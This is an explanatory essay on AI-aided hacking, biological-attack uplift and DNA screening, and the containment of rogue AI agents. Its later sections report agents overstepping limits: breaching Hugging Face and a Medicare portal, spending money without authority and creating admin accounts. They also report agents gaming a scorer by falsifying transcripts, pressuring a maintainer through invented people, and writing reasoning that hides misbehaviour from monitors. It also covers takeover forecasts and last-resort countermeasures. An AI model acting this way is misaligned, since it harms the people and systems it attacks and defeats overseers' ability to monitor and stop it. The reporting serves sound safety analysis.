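The flaws became public a day early, when their catalogue numbers appeared on forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10 (the real score was 9.2). Calif then published a video of its working attack by mistake. On the morning of the 21st, the software supplier Chainguard published packages that already contained the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the official patches came out. Someone had either stolen the details or found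 the flaws independently. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but at least one attacker was still ready to exploit them before the patches came out.

When the patches came out, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right version, and how to tell whether they had installed it. Some government agencies and media organisations took their sites offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely and warned that its wikis might fail too (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). These shutdowns were precautions, and *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that they don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

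Accounts of what attackers did next seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers". But on 30 October Whittaker wrote that the wave of mass hacks he had expected had not come. SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass break-ins by 26 October. The most likely explanation is that attackers made very many attempts, few of which are known to have succeeded.

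By December people were asking whether the response had been an overreaction, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, put that question to the security industry. The lack of a disaster doesn't answer it, because a false alarm and a successful defence would look much the same. Whittaker gives some credit to the secrecy, which lasted long enough for the big hosts to prepare, and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The next flaws may be easier to exploit. Five days after the emergency release, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, described another serious flaw that was not getting an emergency patch.

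### A strong network with nobody on guard

Even an organisation that installs every patch may be vulnerable to an AI that finds new flaws during an attack. By late May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both simulated attacks that AISI was then using as tests. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. AISI had secured this network well and had not planted any flaws in it, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped Calif with PHP, never took over the network.

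The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network either. At a large bank, staff and alarms would have had many chances to detect the intruder.

The result is more worrying for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks. A small water company may have no one watching at night, so a test without defenders is realistic for it. Secure settings and up-to-date software will protect such a company less and less unless a person or program can also detect intruders and respond.

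### Who is still exposed

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners for their reach. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible use of a scarce tool, since one fix from a big supplier protects every customer who installs it. A local hospital or school benefits only if its suppliers took part and it installs their fixes.

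Anthropic widened access again in October. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can now apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. But an organisation needs some expertise to use such a model. A school with only one general IT technician, for example, would get a long list of problems with no one to fix them.

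The PHP flaws affected every version released since 2012, but the official fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. Anyone with an older version had to upgrade, which can break an old website, or hope that another supplier would adapt the fix. Arghire notes that many servers were running outdated versions. Those servers probably host sites that nobody has maintained for years, and Whittaker expected the patching to continue for some time.

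Small organisations do best when someone else handles their security. A school that rented its website from one of the large hosts could have been safe before its staff had heard of the flaws, because the host had received the patch early. Staff at a school that ran its own server had to learn about the flaws, find the patch and make time to install it. Moving to a good host would therefore help many small organisations more than giving them a powerful model, though a failure at that host would affect all its customers at once.

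Anthropic also recommends older measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, an extra check at login and detailed records of activity. Together with offline backups, these are the most realistic protection for an organisation that can't keep up with patches. They still require money and staff time, which Glasswing doesn't provide to small hospitals.

### How the defenders did

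Defenders had clear warning months in advance. Anthropic announced in April what its model could do and said in June that others would follow within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived five months after the June statement, slightly sooner than predicted.

Defenders used the head start unevenly. Large companies repaired much of their own software, and the biggest web hosts were ready for the PHP emergency. But in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws when the head start ended. More than 30,000 possible flaws were still waiting for outside review. On this evidence, a seven-month head start is long enough for an organisation that can find and fix its own flaws, but too short for software that depends on a few unpaid people.

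Society's ability to recover has not been severely tested. Sites that went offline in October could come back once they had patched, and a society can bear that kind of disruption. An attack that shut down hundreds of hospitals at once would be much worse, and nothing in 2026 showed how quickly they could recover. So far the harm from AI-aided hacking looks containable, but that is partly because attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws that defenders left open.

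The next buffer has already begun. If Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right, in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good as those that took over AISI's hardest network. Finding more flaws before then will help very little. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched and the share of small organisations that have installed the patches would be much better measures of defenders' readiness than the number of flaws found.

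## Can biological attacks aided by AI be prevented or contained?

Prevention matters even more for biological attacks than for most hacking, because nobody can recall a contagious disease after it has spread, while a website can come back online once its owner has installed a patch. Some biological weapons, such as toxins, harm only the people they reach directly. The worst case is a germ that passes from person to person, because a single release could affect every country.

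### What an attacker needs besides information

An AI model can supply information, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders can act on each of these separately.

| What the attacker needs | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| Information | AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious users |
| Materials | Suppliers can check orders and customers, laboratories can guard what they store, and customs officers can stop parcels |
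| Equipment | Manufacturers can find out who is buying a machine and build checks into it |
| Practical skill | Laboratories can vet the people they train, and colleagues can report odd behaviour |

A lack of practical skill has probably been the greatest obstacle to biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anybody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. AI would make such attacks more likely if it could replace years of training.

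These obstacles do much less to stop governments. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, whereas a state mostly has to be deterred. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to outlaw the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. But Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, point out that nobody can monitor or refuse requests to a capable model that runs on the user's own computer. As such models improve, protection depends more on the measures in the other three rows of the table.

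### How much AI helps beginners

AI helps beginners a great deal with written biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on hard problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

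In a real laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI. Everyone had internet access and a fully equipped laboratory, and worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

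So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial left out some of a real attacker's problems, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory, but it used AI models from mid-2025.

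The two studies disagree partly because doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined the conversations from the trial, also attributes part of the difference to bad advice from the AI. In one task, joining pieces of DNA, 60 people with AI requested materials and 12 succeeded. Only 29 of the 60 had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so at most 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

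Relying on beginners' lack of laboratory skill to prevent attacks looks increasingly risky. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that basic skills can be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, stock it and fix it when it failed, and its creators did not show that a beginner could use it for dangerous work.

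Trained people may be a bigger danger than beginners, and trials with beginners provide little evidence about them. In September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases of people using Claude for biological research, and Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that all five involved scientists. In one of Anthropic's own trials, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable.

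Estimates of how much any of this raises the risk of an attack rest mostly on judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. But a trial's results may come too late to serve as a warning. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the trial ended, and a month after Moonshot released an open-weight model about as capable overall as o3, one of the models in the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* therefore recommends running trials every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

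### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening is cheap compared with fighting an epidemic, but somebody has to pay for the software and for staff to review doubtful orders. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that companies that screen can lose business to cheaper and faster ones that don't, and that outsiders have had no agreed way to verify a company's claims about its screening.

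The DNA synthesis industry began to discuss the problem about 20 years ago, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2024, the US government issued a screening framework for the research it funds. It ordered a replacement in May 2025 and published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose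 federal funding for up to five years.

The main gap in nucleic acid synthesis screening is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

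Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcome the policy but see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST, the standards agency that has to test the screening systems, will get the money in time.

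Foreign DNA suppliers are a further problem. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* counts 111 companies in the US that make DNA to order, 77 in China and 31 in India, where companies have no legal duty to screen orders. An international screening standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign companies may start screening anyway to keep their American customers.

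Even if most suppliers screened their orders, some dangerous ones could still get through. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that eight in ten companies screen and nine in ten of those would stop a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks a company at random then has a 72 per cent chance of being refused. After trying three companies, the buyer has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that sells, but also a 98 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker only if nobody follows up the refusals, so the new duty to report them is very important. A buyer who already knows which companies don't screen can avoid being refused, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies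 and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

#### The 2025 test of screening software

AI can also help attackers evade screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, aiming to change each sequence enough to hide it while keeping the protein's function. Existing screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. The team then wrote patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to still work.

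The team redesigned the proteins only on computers, so the study did not establish that the altered proteins would be harmful. It also covered only individual proteins, including toxins, and designing a whole virus that spreads well would be a different problem. But the study exposed a real weakness, and the response was good. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team worked discreetly for ten months and distributed the fix to DNA companies around the world. That is fast for a new defence, but twice as long as an open-weight model typically takes to match a closed one.

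NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach that Google DeepMind has since tried, which is to put a hidden mark in proteins designed by AI so that DNA companies could look for it. This might help with designs from tools that add the mark, but an attacker can choose a tool that doesn't.

### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the next task is to detect the disease while few people have it. If infections double every three days, acting two weeks earlier means facing about one twenty-fifth as many cases, for example 2,000 instead of 50,000.

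Doctors and hospitals can report a disease only after people fall ill. Laboratories can sometimes find it sooner in sewage or in samples from travellers. Most routine tests detect particular known germs, but metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it could reveal a germ that nobody was looking for. It costs more, and a new germ can be hard to find among the harmless ones while only a small share of the population is infected.

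Monitoring for biological agents is patchy even in rich countries. The US programme BioWatch, which costs about $80 million a year, has tested the air in more than 30 cities since 2003. It tests for a short list of agents, and a result can take up to 36 hours. Atanda (2026) explains in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Adding sites to an existing monitoring network can take months, but building one in a country without laboratories takes years.

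Officials also have to act on the warning. The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for another six weeks.

### Masks and clean air

Masks and air filters work even when nobody knows which germ is in the air. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air halves that number and masks halve it again, each person infects 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks, even though neither measure is close to perfect. But filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light do little to stop spread between people standing close together, and nothing to stop a disease that spreads through food or insects.

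Masks are the quickest of these defences to buy. In early 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require up to 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year, and the national stockpile held about 12 million. At a dollar each, 3.5 billion masks would cost $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year before storage if they had to be replaced every five years. Reusable respirators last longer and would reduce the number needed. A government could fill such a stockpile in a year or two, but only if it ordered before demand rose elsewhere.

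Cleaning the air in buildings takes longer. In 2023, American engineers published a standard for limiting airborne infection in buildings, but owners don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Ventilation systems commonly last 15 to 20 years, so waiting for owners to replace them would take about that long. Portable filters can protect the most crowded rooms much sooner, and they are useful even without an attack because they also reduce colds and flu.

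### Vaccines and treatments

Covid vaccines arrived faster than any before them. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The American programme to speed up this work cost about $18 billion. Governments and vaccine makers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days.

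Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic, because an outbreak that kept doubling every three days would grow from one person to 8.6 billion in 99 days. Real outbreaks slow well before that, as people become immune or avoid each other, but they can still spread widely before a vaccine is ready, so a vaccine can't be the first line of defence. Masks, clean air and distancing have to hold the disease back while companies test the vaccine and make billions of doses. Near the end of 2021, a year after regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

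Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to improve defences against biological attacks deserves as much attention as the threat. AI may well shorten the search for vaccines and drugs, but trials and manufacturing already took up most of the time needed to produce Covid vaccines in 2020. Defences already exist against some known threats. The US stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and antibiotics can treat anthrax if given early. An unfamiliar virus is harder to defend against, and American support for mRNA vaccines, the fastest to develop, has weakened. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate.

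### Are downstream controls enough?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the AI model, closer to the harm. A model often can't distinguish a student's question from a criminal's, because it has little to go on besides the question. In biology, a DNA supplier can judge better because it knows what the customer wants to make and can ask why. Downstream controls also work against an attacker who uses an open-weight model or no AI at all. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

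The opposing view is that biology favours the attacker. A contagious germ copies itself, while defenders have to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. Defenders also have to protect everyone, because the attacker chooses the germ, the time and the place. A single successful release of a bad enough germ might kill millions, so on this view a control that stops 95 per cent of attempts is not good enough if AI greatly increases their number.

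I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the strongest defences are, but wrong if they take them to be sufficient now. Screening, clean air and stockpiles could together make an attack unlikely to succeed and much less deadly. At present, screening has large gaps, and most buildings have no special protection against airborne disease. Until that changes, refusals by AI companies are worth having even though a determined user can get round them, because they may stop a less capable attacker or delay a more capable one.

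### Years of work and months of warning

If AI's biological skill has kept pace with its general ability, the buffer that began with OpenAI's warning in February 2025 ended in January 2026. The American screening policy will not take full effect until October 2027, 21 months later, and even then it will cover only part of the market.

A buffer of 11 months is long enough to repair screening software, as the *Science* team did, or to buy many of the masks a country would need, but too short to refit buildings or set up a worldwide network for detecting new germs. Governments therefore have to begin those projects without waiting for a clear warning. They had a fairly clear one in 2020, when a natural virus caused the kind of harm people fear from an attack, but they have done little since then to clean the air in buildings.

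The difficulty of laboratory work probably still prevents most beginners from carrying out a biological attack. It hinders trained scientists much less, and the trials of 2025 can't show how much it hinders beginners using the models of late 2026. If someone released a highly contagious germ, today's defences could limit the damage but probably couldn't contain the outbreak. Societies recovered from Covid, but about 15 million more people than normal died in its first two years, and a deliberately chosen germ could be deadlier.

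## Can the damage be limited when AI agents act on their own?

An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser, which carries out long tasks without asking for approval at each step. It can respond to what its opponents do, often before they can act again, whereas a germ does not react when a government hands out masks. When an agent works against the wishes of the people responsible for it, checking customers, refusing requests and punishing offenders do little good, because these measures target people with bad intentions and there may be no such person.

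The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore asks what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. The institute notes Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview seemed to be both its best-aligned model, the one that most reliably behaved as intended, and the one with the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true because a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time is five times as dangerous.

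Toner doesn't extend her case for adaptation to this kind of harm, partly because people have little practice at dealing with it. They got some practice from incidents in 2026. In the best-documented ones, the models lacked safeguards that customers' versions have, so those incidents are better evidence of how people respond than of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

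In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

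Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI but did not examine its response, so the account of that comes mostly from the company itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, it missed several chances to stop the agents:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
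- On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut that system down and resumed testing two days later.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed its agent's role well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about the attack. After an alarm about other activity on its own network, OpenAI made the connection and stopped the tests on 20 July, 12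 days after the agents got online.

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. This was a serious breach for the company, but nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. The attack had begun to fade before OpenAI knew about it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. By then the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

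Cleaning up took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Meanwhile, agents from a different model had used material left by the earlier ones to regain control of an internal system. All these models were on OpenAI's own premises or in its own cloud accounts, which is close to the easiest case for a responder.

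### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
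|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI has found the breach in a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, including four weeks between recording the breach and reporting it. The agency was also slow at times, since the email spent almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public.

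The agent retrieved non-public data and read parts of the server's program files and settings. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have got into three other government systems. Since nobody knew about the breach at the time, the agent presumably stopped when it had the data it was looking for or when its run ended.

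The delay was typical. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another spent somebody else's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. The known harm in these two cases was unauthorised access to data and an unauthorised payment. When misbehaviour was discovered only months later, nobody could have intervened to stop it as it happened.

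OpenAI has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing, and it now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour. But AI does much of this kind of monitoring, and it can itself go wrong. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct, and in October another grader tried to submit false reports about a test.

Anthropic also searched its old records after four of its models' test runs had reached real systems. In those runs, Claude had wrongly assumed that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. After an automated first scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found no further incidents as bad as those four. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a search depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts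 they evaluated. These agents falsified them to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but false records mislead investigators too.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI caught its own incident much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The misbehaviour had started on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days to act before the team noticed.

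AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of other code from the agent and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but thinks harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases because avoiding it depended on people being careful.

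AISI was luckier than OpenAI in that none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment, and ending the runs was enough to stop them. AISI also took its alarm seriously. OpenAI got a usable alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who responded to it let the test continue, so a better alarm would not have helped much.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which it no longer does by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

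Spotting trouble by reading a model's reasoning may become harder. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often concluded on bad grounds that its targets weren't real people. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's excuse would have let the attack go ahead. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

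### Amodei's forecast

In the September essay that set off the calls for a slowdown, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He said this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability and did not predict that a swarm would do this.

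The forecast assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it has since the summer, that the agents stay as misaligned as they were in July, and that nobody adds the necessary safeguards. The assumption about speed has held so far. Two newer OpenAI models have taken over the AISI test network that was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other assumptions are more doubtful. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the July attack as unsafe, and it has since tightened security in its research systems. But one careless developer would be enough, whether or not it is OpenAI.

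Amodei's scenario also requires the swarm to survive without its developer's help. The agents at OpenAI ran on OpenAI's computers, and much of their activity stopped when their runs ended. To last, a swarm would have to copy its model to other data centres, because the best models are far too large for a home computer. It could control millions of hijacked home computers from a few data centres, but defenders could then cut off most of the botnet by finding those centres. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, so they had no obvious reason to keep control of other people's computers afterwards, though an agent with a longer task might.

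A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 therefore seems unlikely. A swarm that hijacks many badly defended computers and causes billions of dollars in damage is much easier to imagine, because it would need only somewhat better agents and another failure like the one in July.

### What an emergency response would involve

Somebody first has to notice that an agent is out of control and decide that this is an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Without a threshold, the decision falls to whoever is on call, as it did at OpenAI. Somani and colleagues want developers to write down who decides what and to hold regular drills.

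Responders also have to find out who or what is behind an attack. RAND ran an exercise four times in which people played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many of them thought current capabilities were too weak for such an attack, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had already spread that far. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. During a similar delay in a larger attack, a government might prepare to retaliate against the wrong country.

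The next step is to shut off the agents' computing power. This is quick if the model runs only in its developer's data centres, where staff can end its runs and lock away the weights. If copies run on rented servers, the companies that own those servers have to find the right accounts and close them. If they run on private machines, someone has to find the building. Agents built on an open-weight model could go wrong as OpenAI's did, but no company would be watching them or able to shut them all down.

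Isolating networks stops agents from spreading and from receiving instructions, but it also cuts off the people who use those networks. A hospital can manage without its network for a few hours if its staff have practised working on paper. Technicians then have to restore the damaged systems from clean backups and replace every password and key the agents might have seen. They can't rush this, because anything left behind may let the same agents, or different ones, back in.

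The speed of the first steps largely determines how hard the last one is. Suppose an agent could copy itself, and the number of machines it controlled doubled every 12 hours. It would control 64 machines after three days, roughly the time AISI needed, and almost 17 million after 12 days, the time OpenAI took. A search with a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each copy would have a 94 per cent chance of finding all 64, but it would miss about 17,000 of the 17 million, and those could start spreading again. The doubling time is invented, and real growth would slow as the easy targets ran out, but a delay of several days could still make an otherwise effective response fail.

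### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It covers only options the US might carry out quickly, without other countries' help and with global reach.

| Option | Intended effect | Main weakness | Cost to society |
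|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power supplies | Buildings shield much of the equipment inside them | Widespread loss of power, and possibly a nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can't easily copy itself or coordinate its copies | There are too many alternative routes | Severe disruption of finance, emergency services, transport and the armed forces |
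| Programs that fight the AI | They use up its computing power or delete it | Nobody has shown that they would work | The programs might get out of control too |

Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 nuclear explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be built in ways that protect them. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Even if those powers did not retaliate, people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting the AI, while its backups survived.

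The internet has few central points where anyone could turn it off. The most promising one for this is the system that translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numbers computers use. American organisations run nine of its 12 groups of central servers, and if all 12 went down, most name lookups would fail about a day later. But an AI could use the numbers directly. Cutting cables and closing the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points would disrupt most traffic without stopping it. All these measures would leave the AI running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

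Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put prevention first. His study doesn't cover local measures such as cutting power to a particular data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. The study is therefore a good reason to act while people can still identify particular targets.

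### Could anything contain a superintelligence?

Some people think this planning is useless against an AI far more capable than its makers. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that controlling such a system is impossible in principle. To control it, people would have to explain its choices, predict its actions, and verify their explanations and predictions. They can't do this reliably even with today's models, and predicting a superintelligence would require being as intelligent as it is. They also couldn't shut it down, because it would exist in many copies and would have prepared for every attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion and stress that humanity would get only one try, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

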